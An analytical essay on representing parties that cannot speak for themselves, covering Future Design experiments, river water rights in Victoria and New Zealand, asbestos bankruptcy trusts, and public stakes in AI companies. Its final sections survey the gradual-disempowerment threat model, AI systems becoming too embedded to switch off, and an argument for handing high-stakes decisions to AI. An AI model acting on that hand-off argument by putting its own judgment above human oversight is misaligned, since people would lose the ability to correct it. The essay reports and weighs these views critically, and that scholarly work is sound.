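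Byskov and Hyams argue in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* that communities already suffering from climate change should represent future generations in climate policy, because they know what it is like to live with food shortages, unsafe water and extreme weather. Scientific advisers can give a commissioner data but not that experience. Byskov and Hyams also cite psychological research which found that shared experience tends to produce empathy, and that empathy makes people more willing to help. If they are right, these representatives would be less likely to misjudge or neglect future people's interests.

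The argument about knowledge is the stronger of the two. A farmer who has lost crops to drought can correct a planner's assumptions about how people cope. But she also has an urgent claim on money that could otherwise protect people in 2100, and empathy does not always lead to action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a similar letter presented as coming from their own future child. Both letters increased the parents' concern for future generations, but neither detectably changed their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity. Reading a letter is much less powerful than losing a harvest, so this result does not refute Byskov and Hyams, but it weakens their assumption that empathy leads to help.

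### Future Design: playing the part of later people

Since the early 2010s, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues in Japan have asked people to act as members of future generations. They call this approach Future Design. The Future Design Research Center traces the idea to the Iroquois, who are said to have considered important decisions from the viewpoint of people seven generations ahead.

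The first experiment took place in 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the one they chose. The first group in each sequence could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group; otherwise they stayed the same. Five groups that always took the larger sum would earn 9,000 yen in total, compared with 13,500 yen if they always took the smaller one. But later groups could not repay an earlier group for taking the smaller sum.

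In some sequences, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. This member still received a share of the group's money, which gave them a financial reason to do the job badly. In *Future design*, a review of the field, Saijo (2025) reports that 28% of groups without such a member chose the sustainable option, and 60% of groups with one did. About 54% of the other members in these groups also ended up in favour of the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in the ordinary groups.

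The result is less certain than it looks. The 60 groups belonged to only 12 sequences, and each group could see what earlier groups in its sequence had chosen, so their decisions were not independent. The students may also have wanted to please the professors running the experiment.

*Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2016) reports a repeat of the game with 504 people in Bangladesh. The representative made no difference in the capital, Dhaka. In northern farming villages, 36 of 42 groups with a representative chose the sustainable option, compared with 31 of 42 without one. A gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in six. The villagers chose the sustainable option more often without a representative than the Japanese students had with one, so who is deciding may matter more than whether anyone speaks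 for the future.

*Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2023) describes a later version of the method, in which all three members first play the next generation and say what they would want the present one to choose. They then return to their own role and decide, voting if the two answers differ. In Nepal, another team left out the role-playing and recorded each decision's reasons for later groups to read. Saijo reports large effects from both changes.

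| Where | What the researchers changed | Sustainable choices without the change | With the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kochi, students | One member speaks for later groups | 28% | 60% |
| Dhaka | One member speaks for later groups | About 30% | About 30% |
| Bangladeshi villages | One member speaks for later groups | 74% | 86% |
| Dhaka | Everyone first plays the next generation | About 30% | Over 80% |
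| Nepal | Later groups can read the reasons | 64% | 85% |

In all these games, the players knew what later groups needed, which was more money. The experiments therefore test ways to stop people neglecting later groups, and provide no evidence that people who take the role of a future generation can work out what it will want.

Later studies are closer to real policy, and their results are mixed. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, surveyed 950 people in Taiwan. About half of them imagined travelling to 2050, described what they found, and compared climate policies as representatives of future generations. This group was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to prefer a carbon tax to no tax. However, nobody had to pay the tax, and the instructions made it fairly clear which answer the researchers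 hoped for. Kuo and colleagues also mention a study in which the same kind of exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

*When money is not enough* (2026) reports two experiments, each with more than 1,000 people, in which participants shared a limited resource. Knowing that their decisions would affect a later generation made them more likely to use it sustainably. Moderate payments alone did not have this effect, but combining payments with that knowledge worked best.

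The best-known practical use of Future Design is in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan that spent six months in 2015 preparing a plan for 2060. Residents who planned from the present worried about problems such as a shortage of nursing homes. Others put on festival coats and imagined living in 2060 at their current age. They were more inventive, and proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to Kenji Miyazawa, an author who had climbed it. At a later session on the water supply, residents proposed raising their own water rates, and the town raised them. Kyoto, Matsumoto and other places have since tried the method, and Japan's finance ministry set up a group to promote it.

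The rise in water rates is the most impressive result, because the people who proposed it would have to pay. But Saijo, who founded the approach, does not compare Yahaba with a similar town that planned in the usual way. And no one can check whether people in 2060 will want a park named after Miyazawa, or whether the idea mostly reflects what residents liked in 2015.

### Can anyone represent a party that cannot answer?

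Sceptics think that all these methods misdescribe what a proxy does. They argue that we can consider unborn people but not represent them, because the unborn can't authorise a representative or hold her to account, so a commissioner is only an adviser with opinions about the future. Future people will also disagree with one another about taxes and climate policy, as people do now, so they have no single set of interests for her to put forward. In an article for the Blog of the APA, González-Ricoy reports the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that speaking for people who can't contradict you is a convenient way to pursue your own agenda.

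One reply draws on the political theorist Michael Saward, who describes representation as a public claim to speak for others, which people can accept or reject. If a commissioner argues that people in 2080 will need a particular aquifer, hydrologists can challenge her forecast, campaigners can offer a different view of those people's needs, and journalists can ask who benefits from her advice. This scrutiny should catch factual mistakes and hidden motives fairly well, but it is less likely to catch a bias towards the present, because everyone taking part is alive now. Setälä accepts that limit and suggests that randomly chosen citizens' panels include several people who speak for future generations, so that they can disagree with one another.

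Byskov and Hyams offer a stricter test by asking whether future people would approve of the representative if they could. They compare this to a relative who decides on treatment for an unconscious patient by considering what the patient would have chosen. But the relative may have heard the patient's opinions for decades, and the unborn have never expressed any. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued more generally that if a solution is plainly fair, its fairness is the reason to adopt it, and an imagined agreement adds nothing. Byskov and Hyams think their argument works either way, since future people would presumably approve of someone who weighed their interests fairly. The test does not help with rivers, because they cannot approve of anything.

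The sceptics seem right that proxies lack something ordinary representatives have, and public scrutiny replaces only part of it. The experiment in Nepal suggests that scrutiny is still worth having, since people chose more sustainably when later groups could read their reasons. But those groups were real people in the same study, and a minister explaining her decisions to readers in 2150 may feel much less pressure.

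A proxy's lack of authorisation matters most when she gives up the party's claim, for example by settling a lawsuit or accepting money in return for allowing a dam. It matters less when she objects to a project or demands reasons, because she then needs only to be a credible critic, and a mistake can be argued over later. Many courts require a judge to approve any settlement made for a child, who cannot authorise one either. A similar rule would be a sensible safeguard for rivers and future generations.

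### Why proxies drift towards the living

People who set out to speak for the unborn often end up speaking for the young. *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* (Tasaki and Kameyama, 2024) introduces a collection of research in which "future generations" generally covers both young people and the unborn. In work on company boards, Lancaster University uses the term for people about 30 years younger than the average chief executive, many of whom must already have children. Much of the advice from Wales's commissioner, on subjects such as local energy schemes and preventing illness, would also help people alive today.

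This is partly because living people are easier to learn about. A commissioner can survey teenagers, invite them to meetings and find out whether a policy helped them. They can also thank her in public, which helps an office that needs political support. Courts add to this focus on the living when they require a living claimant, as Germany's did in the climate case. Setälä also notes that people without names or faces arouse little empathy.

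Even when people think about the distant future, they may care mainly about their own successors. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two studies, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, that used a version of the game from Kochi. People chose more sustainably when the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and more selfishly when the benefits would go to outsiders. This happened both with groups the researchers had created and with groups based on Japanese or Chinese nationality. A national commissioner may therefore find it easier to win support for protecting her own country's descendants than for protecting people downstream in another country.

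Appointing young people as proxies does not solve this. Someone aged 20 in 2026 will be 94 in 2100, so she has a personal stake in most of this century but not in later ones. Setälä sees no guarantee that young people care more about the future than adults do. In workshops where participants play future residents, Saijo has found older people more imaginative than younger ones, though he calls this a subjective impression.

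A proxy could make the drift easier to spot by stating when most of the benefit of each recommendation will arrive. An office whose recommendations all bring most of their benefit by 2050 may be useful, but mostly to people who can already vote or soon will.

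## Property and money held for the absent party

A river's proxy usually has to persuade someone else to provide what the river needs. She can ask a minister to leave more water in the channel, but the minister can refuse. If the river owns the water, a farmer who wants it has to buy or lease it. If they fail to agree, the water stays in the river, so ownership gives the river the fall-back that the weak party in Nash's model lacked.

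An absent party such as a river still needs someone to manage its property, but it loses that property only if the manager gives it up or somebody takes it away. If the river has only a representative to speak for it, it can lose whenever officials do nothing.

### Victoria: owning water on behalf of rivers

Since 2011, a public body in the Australian state of Victoria has owned water rights that it must by law use for the health of rivers and wetlands. The body, called the Victorian Environmental Water Holder, is run by three part-time commissioners. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* lists 25 entitlements and 107 water shares as of June 2025, which together yield about 674.5 billion litres in an average year. Some of these rights are to a set volume, and others are to a percentage of the inflow to a reservoir, such as 9.45% at Blue Rock.

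Every year local waterway managers propose where the water should go. The commissioners can release it, save it for the next year, sell it or buy more. In some places they can also use the same water twice, because water released for an upstream stretch earns a credit for use further downstream. In the Murray system, these credits came to 558,323 megalitres in 2024-25.

For 2025-26 the Victorian Environmental Water Holder (2025) capped its sales at 17,000 megalitres and said it would sell only if it could meet the environmental needs it foresaw. The average prices below are calculated from the past sales listed in its *Corporate Plan 2026-27 to 2029-30*.

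| Year | Water sold (megalitres) | Revenue (A$) | Average price per megalitre (A$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018-19 | 10,000 | 4.86 million | 486 |
| 2019-20 and 2020-21 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2021-22 | 12,000 | 0.69 million | 58 |
| 2022-23 | 45,000 | 0.66 million | 15 |
| 2023-24 | 35,978 | 0.83 million | 23 |
| 2024-25 | 35,086 | 5.20 million | 148 |
| 2025-26 (forecast in March 2026) | 10,000 | 4.64 million | 464 |

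Water is worth most when it is scarce. The Holder expected to earn about seven times as much from selling 10,000 megalitres in the dry year of 2025-26 as it had from selling 45,000 in the wet year of 2022-23. It can spend the proceeds on buying water elsewhere or on using its own water more efficiently. For example, it helped pay for a 230-metre pipeline to Kinnairds Wetland to replace a 16-kilometre drain that lost a lot of water.

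In a drought, the Holder mainly tries to protect refuges, where fish and other wildlife can survive until the rivers recover. It saves water for this purpose, and at the end of 2024-25 it carried over about a third of that year's supply, though it could not use all of this immediately. It has also put money from water sales into connecting four pools on the lower Wimmera River to a pipeline, so that managers can top them up after the river stops flowing.

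A right to a share of a river provides less water when the river is low. In 2024-25, when parts of the state had their driest start to a year on record, managers fully achieved 130 of the 215 waterings they judged necessary, partly achieved 59 and missed 26. In 2022-23 they missed only two of 265. According to the corporate plan, climate change is also reducing the environment's water more than the water available to farms and towns.

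These scores measure whether enough water arrived at the right time, not whether wildlife benefited. They also depend on other owners' water. Only 19% of the environmental water delivered in 2024-25 came from the Holder's own rights. The federal government's equivalent body provided 60%, and an interstate programme for the Murray provided the rest.

Evidence about wildlife is better here than for most of the rivers with legal rights. The Arthur Rylah Institute's *Victorian Environmental Flows Monitoring and Assessment Program (VEFMAP) Stage 7* (2026) draws on more than 20 years of fish surveys in 26 waterways. Most species, including Murray cod, declined during the drought of 2000 to 2010 and have increased since, although silver perch and a few others have not. Murray cod and river blackfish were more abundant in waterways with fewer days of very low flow, which environmental water can help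 to prevent. But because of gaps in the data, researchers had little ability to measure how much of the recovery was due to environmental water.

*Achievement of environmental outcomes in Victoria's Murray-Darling Basin waterways* (2024), by the state environment department (DEECA), assessed changes at 54 watered sites since 2012. Threatened species had improved at about half of the monitored sites and stayed the same at most of the others, which sometimes meant that a site remained in poor condition. The department has an interest in good results, and scientists and managers based the ratings on their own judgement as well as monitoring data. Floods, fish stocking and new vegetation also contributed to the changes. So there is strong evidence that ownership got water to the rivers, and reasonable but incomplete evidence that the water helped the fish.

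### The Whanganui: a riverbed and a fund, but no water

New Zealand's Whanganui River has legal personality, which Victoria's rivers lack, but it owns less of what a river needs. According to the commentary on the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, the settlement was unique in making the river the owner of its own bed. The river received only the parts of the bed that the Crown had owned. It also got a NZ$30 million fund for its health, and the Crown paid NZ$1 million towards the new legal framework, according to the Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*. The Whanganui Chronicle reports that the settlement included a further NZ$80 million in financial redress.

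As E-Tangata explains, the common law treats a river's water separately from its bed, and nobody can privately own water while it is flowing. The Crown controls the right to use it, and a company that wants to take water from the Whanganui applies to a regional council for a permit. The river's guardians can object, but unlike the Holder in Victoria, they have no water to sell or withhold.

Owning the riverbed may help the guardians when somebody wants to build on it, though New Zealand's Parliament kept certain existing interests in force. The contestable fund gives no right to the river's flow, but groups with an interest in the river can apply to it for grants. If its managers spent only a 4% annual return, they would have about NZ$1.2 million a year, enough for some planting or fencing along the banks.

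### People who are not yet ill

The United States has used property to protect people who will become ill from asbestos. Asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure, when the company responsible may already have paid everything it had to earlier victims. The later victims are usually alive when the company goes bankrupt, but most don't know they will have a claim.

Under section 524(g) of the US bankruptcy code, a company can transfer its asbestos liabilities and some of its assets to a trust, which then pays both present and future victims. The Government Accountability Office's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) counted 60 such trusts, set up since 1988 with about $37 billion in total. Present claimants vote on the plan for a trust, and the court appoints a representative for future claimants. The representative can have real power afterwards. Under the rules of the Celotex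 Trust (2021), for example, the trustees must consult the representative on some decisions and get the representative's consent for others.

The hardest decision is how much to pay now. Suppose a trust holds 100, present claims total 100, and future claims will total 300. The trustees could pay present claims in full or pay everyone the same percentage. They might also aim for equal percentages but wrongly predict that future claims will total only 100.

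| What the trustees do | Present claimants receive | Future claimants receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay present claims in full | 100 (100% of their claims) | 0 |
| Pay everyone the same percentage | 25 (25%) | 75 (25%) |
| Pay 50% because they underestimate future claims | 50 (50%) | 50 (about 17%) |

The first trust, set up after the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, made the most expensive mistake. When it opened in 1988, it paid claims in full, in the order they arrived. The company had expected at most 100,000 claimants. Lederer (2005), testifying to the US Senate on the trust's behalf, said it had cut payments from 100% of a claim's value to 10%, and later to 5%. For the same injury, a person with a $200,000 claim would have received the full amount at first but only $10,000 after the second cut.

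The court had appointed a representative for future victims in the Manville bankruptcy too, so having one was not enough. Lederer stressed that forecasts of claims had often been wrong, but saw no other way for present victims to receive anything in their lifetimes. Trustees can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by starting with a low percentage. In the example, they could pay present claimants 20% and add the other 5% once they know the total. They could hardly ask sick people to return an overpayment.

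The Manville trust has still compensated people who could not have recovered money by suing a vanished company. By 2026, according to the law firm Motley Rice, it had paid more than $5 billion to over one million people, many of whom became ill long after the bankruptcy.

### Why present and future victims need separate lawyers

In the early 1990s, a group of companies also tried to settle future asbestos claims without going bankrupt. They reached a settlement with lawyers for a huge class of people exposed to asbestos. The same lawyers negotiated for those who were already ill and those who were not. The trial court approved the settlement. According to *Mass tort class actions*, the judge found no material conflict between the two groups and thought that dividing them into subclasses would be costly and confusing.

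The appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997). People who were already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while those who might become ill later wanted a large fund that would keep its value. The settlement did not adjust its payments for inflation. That matters little to someone who collects this year, but at 3% inflation a fixed payment loses about 45% of its value in 20 years. The Court also doubted that people who did not know they had been exposed could ever receive proper notice of the settlement, though it did not decide that point.

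The partial dissent, as summarised in Casebriefs' *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor*, accepted the conflict but considered such conflicts common, and saw value in one court looking after everyone's interests. Separate representatives cost money that could go to victims, but a judge who reviews a finished settlement can't easily tell what a lawyer working only for future victims would have won. The U.S. Supreme Court took the same view two years later in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard*, another asbestos case.

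As in the asbestos example, a commissioner who speaks for both today's children and the unborn faces a conflict when the two groups compete for the same budget.

### How an absent party can lose what it owns

The people who manage an absent party's property may owe their positions to someone who wants to spend it. A court appoints the representative for future asbestos victims, but the bankrupt company often proposes the candidate and wants someone who will approve its plan. A tough negotiator may therefore get less work than an agreeable one. The representative's fees also come out of money that could otherwise pay claims.

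Present claimants, by contrast, are well organised. Overlawyered, a blog critical of this kind of litigation, alleges that their lawyers controlled the Manville trust's claimants committee and wrote the trust's procedures to suit themselves, requiring little proof of injury. Shelley, Cohn and Arnold argue that many trusts deliberately make it hard to find out what claimants have received, which lets some people collect twice for the same injury, from a trust and from a solvent company, and leaves less for future victims. Neither source is neutral, but the incentives they describe are real, because any money a trust saves goes to people who have not yet hired a lawyer.

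In Victoria, the state has benefited from the rivers' property without taking any water, by cutting the Holder's funding. It allocated A$30 million for the four years to mid-2028, then required the Holder to give up A$2.5 million and later a further A$4.8 million. The Holder now relies increasingly on water sales to cover its running costs. Its reserves, all of which come from trade, are due to fall from A$11.1 million in June 2026 to A$0.5 million in June 2030. Money that could have bought water or pipelines will pay for work that the government used to fund. Relying on sales also gives the Holder a reason to sell in dry years, when prices are highest and rivers most need the water. The Holder lists having too little water left after a sale among its risks.

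Ownership can also fail completely if the government changes the rules. Victoria's water minister can amend the Holder's entitlements. In 1903, New Zealand's Parliament passed a law declaring that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. It did not consult the Whanganui iwi, even though the Treaty of Waitangi was supposed to protect their claim to the river. More than a century later, the settlement transferred those parts of the bed to the river. A title's security depends on the courts, which usually have to apply whatever law parliament passes.

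### Shares in AI wealth

Several recent proposals would give people an income from AI that does not depend on anyone needing their work. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies voluntarily donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", which would pay dividends to citizens. *Wind of change*, a 2026 newsletter article, recounts a small precedent in the United States. In August 2025, the government converted $8.9 billion of grants into a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, without votes or board seats. The shares later rose nearly sixfold, which would make the stake worth about $52 billion.

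In June, Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, calling for a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other AI companies. A public fund would hold the shares, and the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens. Value the Markets' *Senator Sanders' Proposal for Public Ownership of AI Firms* reports that an independent commission would run the fund, which Sanders thought could reach $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would give each American about $1,000. To pay everyone $20,000 at the same rate, the fund would need about $140 trillion.

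The idea also has some support on the right. According to Prospect, President Trump appeared to share Sanders's enthusiasm for giving the public a stake, and Vice President Vance indicated that the White House would support government ownership of AI shares. But Fortune (2026) notes that income from the government's existing shareholdings has no defined purpose, and that no rule would direct income from AI shares to people who lose their jobs. Without such a rule, the government could easily divert the fund to other spending. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports Sanders's two goals, public control and shared wealth, but disagrees about how to achieve them.

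All these plans depend on enforcement. A share is valuable because a court can order a company to pay its owners and let them vote, and because officials can make the company obey. The OpenAI proposal has another weakness, since a company that donates shares voluntarily can stop. Sanders's plan would give the public votes and board seats, but these would matter only while directors followed the company's rules and the government could punish those who didn't.

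The enforcement might well last, because powerful owners need property law to protect them from one another. Victoria's irrigators have reason to respect the Holder's water because the same system protects their own. AI companies depend on courts in dealings with competitors, lenders and suppliers, so a company that openly ignored its public shareholders might make its other investors nervous.

But a legal system can protect the strong from each other while excluding the weak. The 1903 law took riverbeds from Māori without putting most other landowners at risk. Hume's contemporaries had an elaborate law of property and still denied many women its protection. People buy and sell land with little regard for the animals that live on it, and this has not made human titles less secure. If AI systems came to do the work of judges, police and soldiers, the public's shares would be safe only while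 those systems, or whoever directed them, chose to enforce the public's rights.

Owners can also lose influence without anyone taking their shares. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren compares AI to the industrial revolution, when factories brought higher returns than land and could expand much faster. Industrialists who had started with far less soon overtook the landowners, who kept their land. Suppose the public owns half of a group of AI companies worth 100. If those companies grow to 500 while new ones worth 4,500 appear, the public's holding rises from 50 to 250, but its share of the total falls from 50% to 5%. People would be richer but could still be outbid for land or energy, or have much less influence over the government that enforces their ownership.

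A fund could partly prevent this by reinvesting its income in new companies, though it would then have less to pay out. Alternatively, the government could take shares in every AI company that grew beyond a certain size, instead of taxing the existing ones once. That would keep the public's stake up to date, but the government would have to be strong enough to collect from each new company, including ones more powerful than any it had taxed before.

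## How people facing more capable AI differ from rivers and the unborn

A public stake in AI companies protects people only as far as the government is willing to enforce it, so it matters why governments look after their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments do so largely because they need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could remove that need even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. People would then be in much the same position as a river, except that others would once have needed their cooperation.

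### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

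In the economy, people have influence through their wages. Pay for work accounts for about 60% of the United States' GDP, and consumer spending for about 70%. A café sells coffee because people want it and can afford it, and most can afford it because an employer needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, less money reaches workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes also put less pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with software.

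States have needed people too. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Automated forces would remove that limit on a ruler's power, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to test. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems write, recommend and spread most material, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

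Losses in one area then weaken people in the others. A company that has automated its work can spend some of its profit lobbying against limits on AI. The government could tax that company and support the people who lost their jobs, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back, since a company or country that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a faster rival. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and perhaps even the ability to feed themselves.

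Most of this is a prediction, but states that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence. They need their citizens' taxes less, and their citizens often have less say in government. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives a more accurate description in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He says many relatives of the Saudi royal family hold comfortable made-up jobs and have very little room for political action.

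Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and oil money did not change that. But Norway still needs its workers and taxes them heavily, so it does not show how a government would behave if it needed almost nobody.

### Would people let this happen?

Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by arguing that even if AI is better at everything, hiring a person should still be worthwhile at some wage, because AI systems can then concentrate on what they do best. Duvenaud accepts the principle but points out that employing people has costs beyond wages. If an hour of someone's work adds $5 to a company's output, but checking that work and waiting for it costs $6, the company would not hire them even if they worked for nothing.

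Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI to form before the most advanced systems arrive, and these may redirect or reverse the course of events.

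Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice and organise, and answered that the companies gaining from AI would use their money to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička's objection seems strong for the next few years, while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders, but it is weaker for a later period when neither threat matters. Resistance could also speed up automation, because repeated strikes give an employer more reason to replace the strikers.

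Another objection is that people can protect themselves through politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, proposes new law for those agents but expects the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment to be political, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar outcome, in which voters keep their formal authority but lose the expertise to challenge decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they have better ways to contest decisions. Those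 figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real dates.

A more practical worry is that stopping an AI system may become too disruptive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal right to switch a system off but no workable way to manage without it. A hospital that has let its scheduling staff go is unlikely to turn off the software that replaced them. Independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills, and rehearsed procedures for switching over would protect people's fall-back position in bargaining and make a refusal to keep using the system more credible.

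The most hopeful objection is that AI systems could help people defend themselves. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues its users' interests, could represent people in lawmaking they are unable to follow. Duvenaud calls such help the biggest reason for hope, but he notes that good advice doesn't always solve coordination problems, since countries can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. He adds that governments may not let citizens have AI that is fully on their side, particularly if it could organise an effective protest.

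*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If assistants lead those teams away from their human members' values, but the teams win because they are faster, important work could stop reflecting what people want while people still do some of it.

None of these replies refutes the objections, and Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive account of how people would lose even a small share of AI wealth. The argument is best understood as describing a pressure whose strength nobody has measured. It still gives reason to take the comparison with rivers and future generations seriously.

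### Comparing the three cases

| | Rivers | Unborn people | People facing more capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can they correct their proxy? | No | No | Yes |
| Does anyone need their cooperation? | No | No | Yes, though AI may reduce the need |
| Did they design what they face? | No | No | Yes, people build and train AI systems |
| Can their proxy understand the decision? | Usually | Usually | Perhaps not |
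| Who settles disputes? | Courts run by people | Courts run by people | Courts run by people, which may come to rely on AI |

People facing more capable AI can object to a plan made for them, which is a large advantage over rivers and the unborn. The communities along the Atrato, for example, objected to having a single guardian and ended up with 14. Living people can also complain that a policy has failed, so their proxy has less need to guess what they want.

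People also decide how to build the AI systems they will face, whereas a river cannot influence the character of a mining company and the unborn cannot influence that of their ancestors. Developers can try to train a system to explain itself, accept correction and stop when told, but the methods are imperfect and few people work on them. People outside AI companies have this advantage only if governments or customers can influence what the companies do.

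Competent proxies are harder to find for people facing more capable AI than for rivers. A river's guardian is usually as capable as the officials on the other side. At Los Cedros, the Ombudsman's Office could read the environment ministry's management plan and see that the ministry had not carried out any of the measures. A person checking a national budget drawn up by a far more capable AI might be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one, or might need another AI to explain the budget.

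A person facing more capable AI could still check some results without understanding how the AI produced them. Anyone can see whether a mining company has left a forest, and a patient knows whether she is still in pain. But results come too late when a decision is hard to reverse, and an official can blame a bad result on something else.

People and rivers have both relied on courts, but this may be where the comparison is weakest. Los Cedros survived because human judges overruled a human government. Kulveit and colleagues note that lawyers already use AI to draft contracts and analyse documents, and think it could later help write laws, interpret them and even decide cases. Law might then become so complicated that people could not use it without AI.

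A judge who uses AI to find earlier cases can still read them and disagree. The danger is greater if she can't check its work, or if everyone involved depends on the same system. If one company's model drafted a ministry's decision, advised the citizen who challenged it and summarised the case for the judge, a single flaw could mislead all three.

Rivers and future generations are weaker than living people, who act as their guardians. If people become the weaker party, a guardian as capable as the AI systems it has to check would probably have to be an AI too.

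### Adult guardianship

In adult guardianship, which California calls conservatorship, a judge finds that someone cannot manage her own affairs and gives a more capable person the power to decide for her. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines well-meaning AI taking on this role for everyone. People would voluntarily hand over one decision after another because the AI chose better, until insisting on their own choices seemed unreasonable.

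Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears, who lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Her father gained control of her money, her work and her daily schedule, although she was well enough to choreograph dances and perform on world tours. In June 2021 she told the judge that she just wanted her life back.

Britney Spears's conservatorship shows that someone can remain under a guardian for years while appearing capable to outsiders. It is weaker evidence about guardians who mean well, because Spears denied that the arrangement was good for her. She also had a court to appeal to and fans who campaigned for her release. If everyone were under the same guardian, there might be no independent court to end the arrangement.

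Krook also worries that people lose abilities they stop using. He cites a survey of 319 office and professional workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey does not show that AI caused the difference, because the workers were describing their own behaviour and people who think less critically may trust AI more. But the concern is reasonable, and losing abilities would make guardianship hard to leave, since someone who has not managed money for ten years, for example, will find it difficult to prove that she can.

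Krook goes too far in claiming that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. People let pilots fly them and surgeons operate on them, and few feel less free as a result. The important difference between surgery and guardianship is that a patient can refuse the operation or find another surgeon, while a person under guardianship can't dismiss her guardian.

Legal reforms have tried to help people without taking away their decisions. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires governments to recognise disabled people's legal capacity and provide the support they need to use it. In 2015 Texas passed a law on supported decision-making agreements, in which an adult chooses someone to help her gather information, understand her options and communicate her choice. The helper may not choose for her. After the Spears case, California changed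 its law in 2022 to make courts consider such alternatives before approving a conservatorship.

These reforms require courts to ask whether someone could decide with help, not just whether she is competent. It is less clear whether people live better as a result. Courts are likely to appoint guardians for those with the most severe difficulties, so simply comparing people who have guardians with people who have support would make supported decision-making look better than it is.

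The same approach could let people use AI advice and still make the final decision themselves. It would not fully solve the problem of unequal ability, because a helper can influence a choice by deciding which options to mention. Relatives and social workers may notice when a human helper does this, but they would find it much harder to notice with an AI that understood the options better than any of them.

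### The case for handing decisions to AI

Some people think humans should not keep the final say. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for eventually giving AI most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

Adelstein argues that AI could become wiser, kinder and quicker than any human government. Almost every past society committed terrible wrongs that seemed normal at the time, and ours is probably no exception. His example is wild animals, whose suffering hardly any government considers. Conscious computer programs, if they are possible, might one day vastly outnumber people and be just as easy to ignore. An AI that reflected carefully on ethics might treat both better than human voters would.

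The history of guardians for rivers and future generations gives this argument some support. Governments have left guardians' posts unfilled, cut their budgets and ignored their advice, even when listening would have required little of them. If people treat absent parties this badly, it is fair to ask whether someone else would treat them better.

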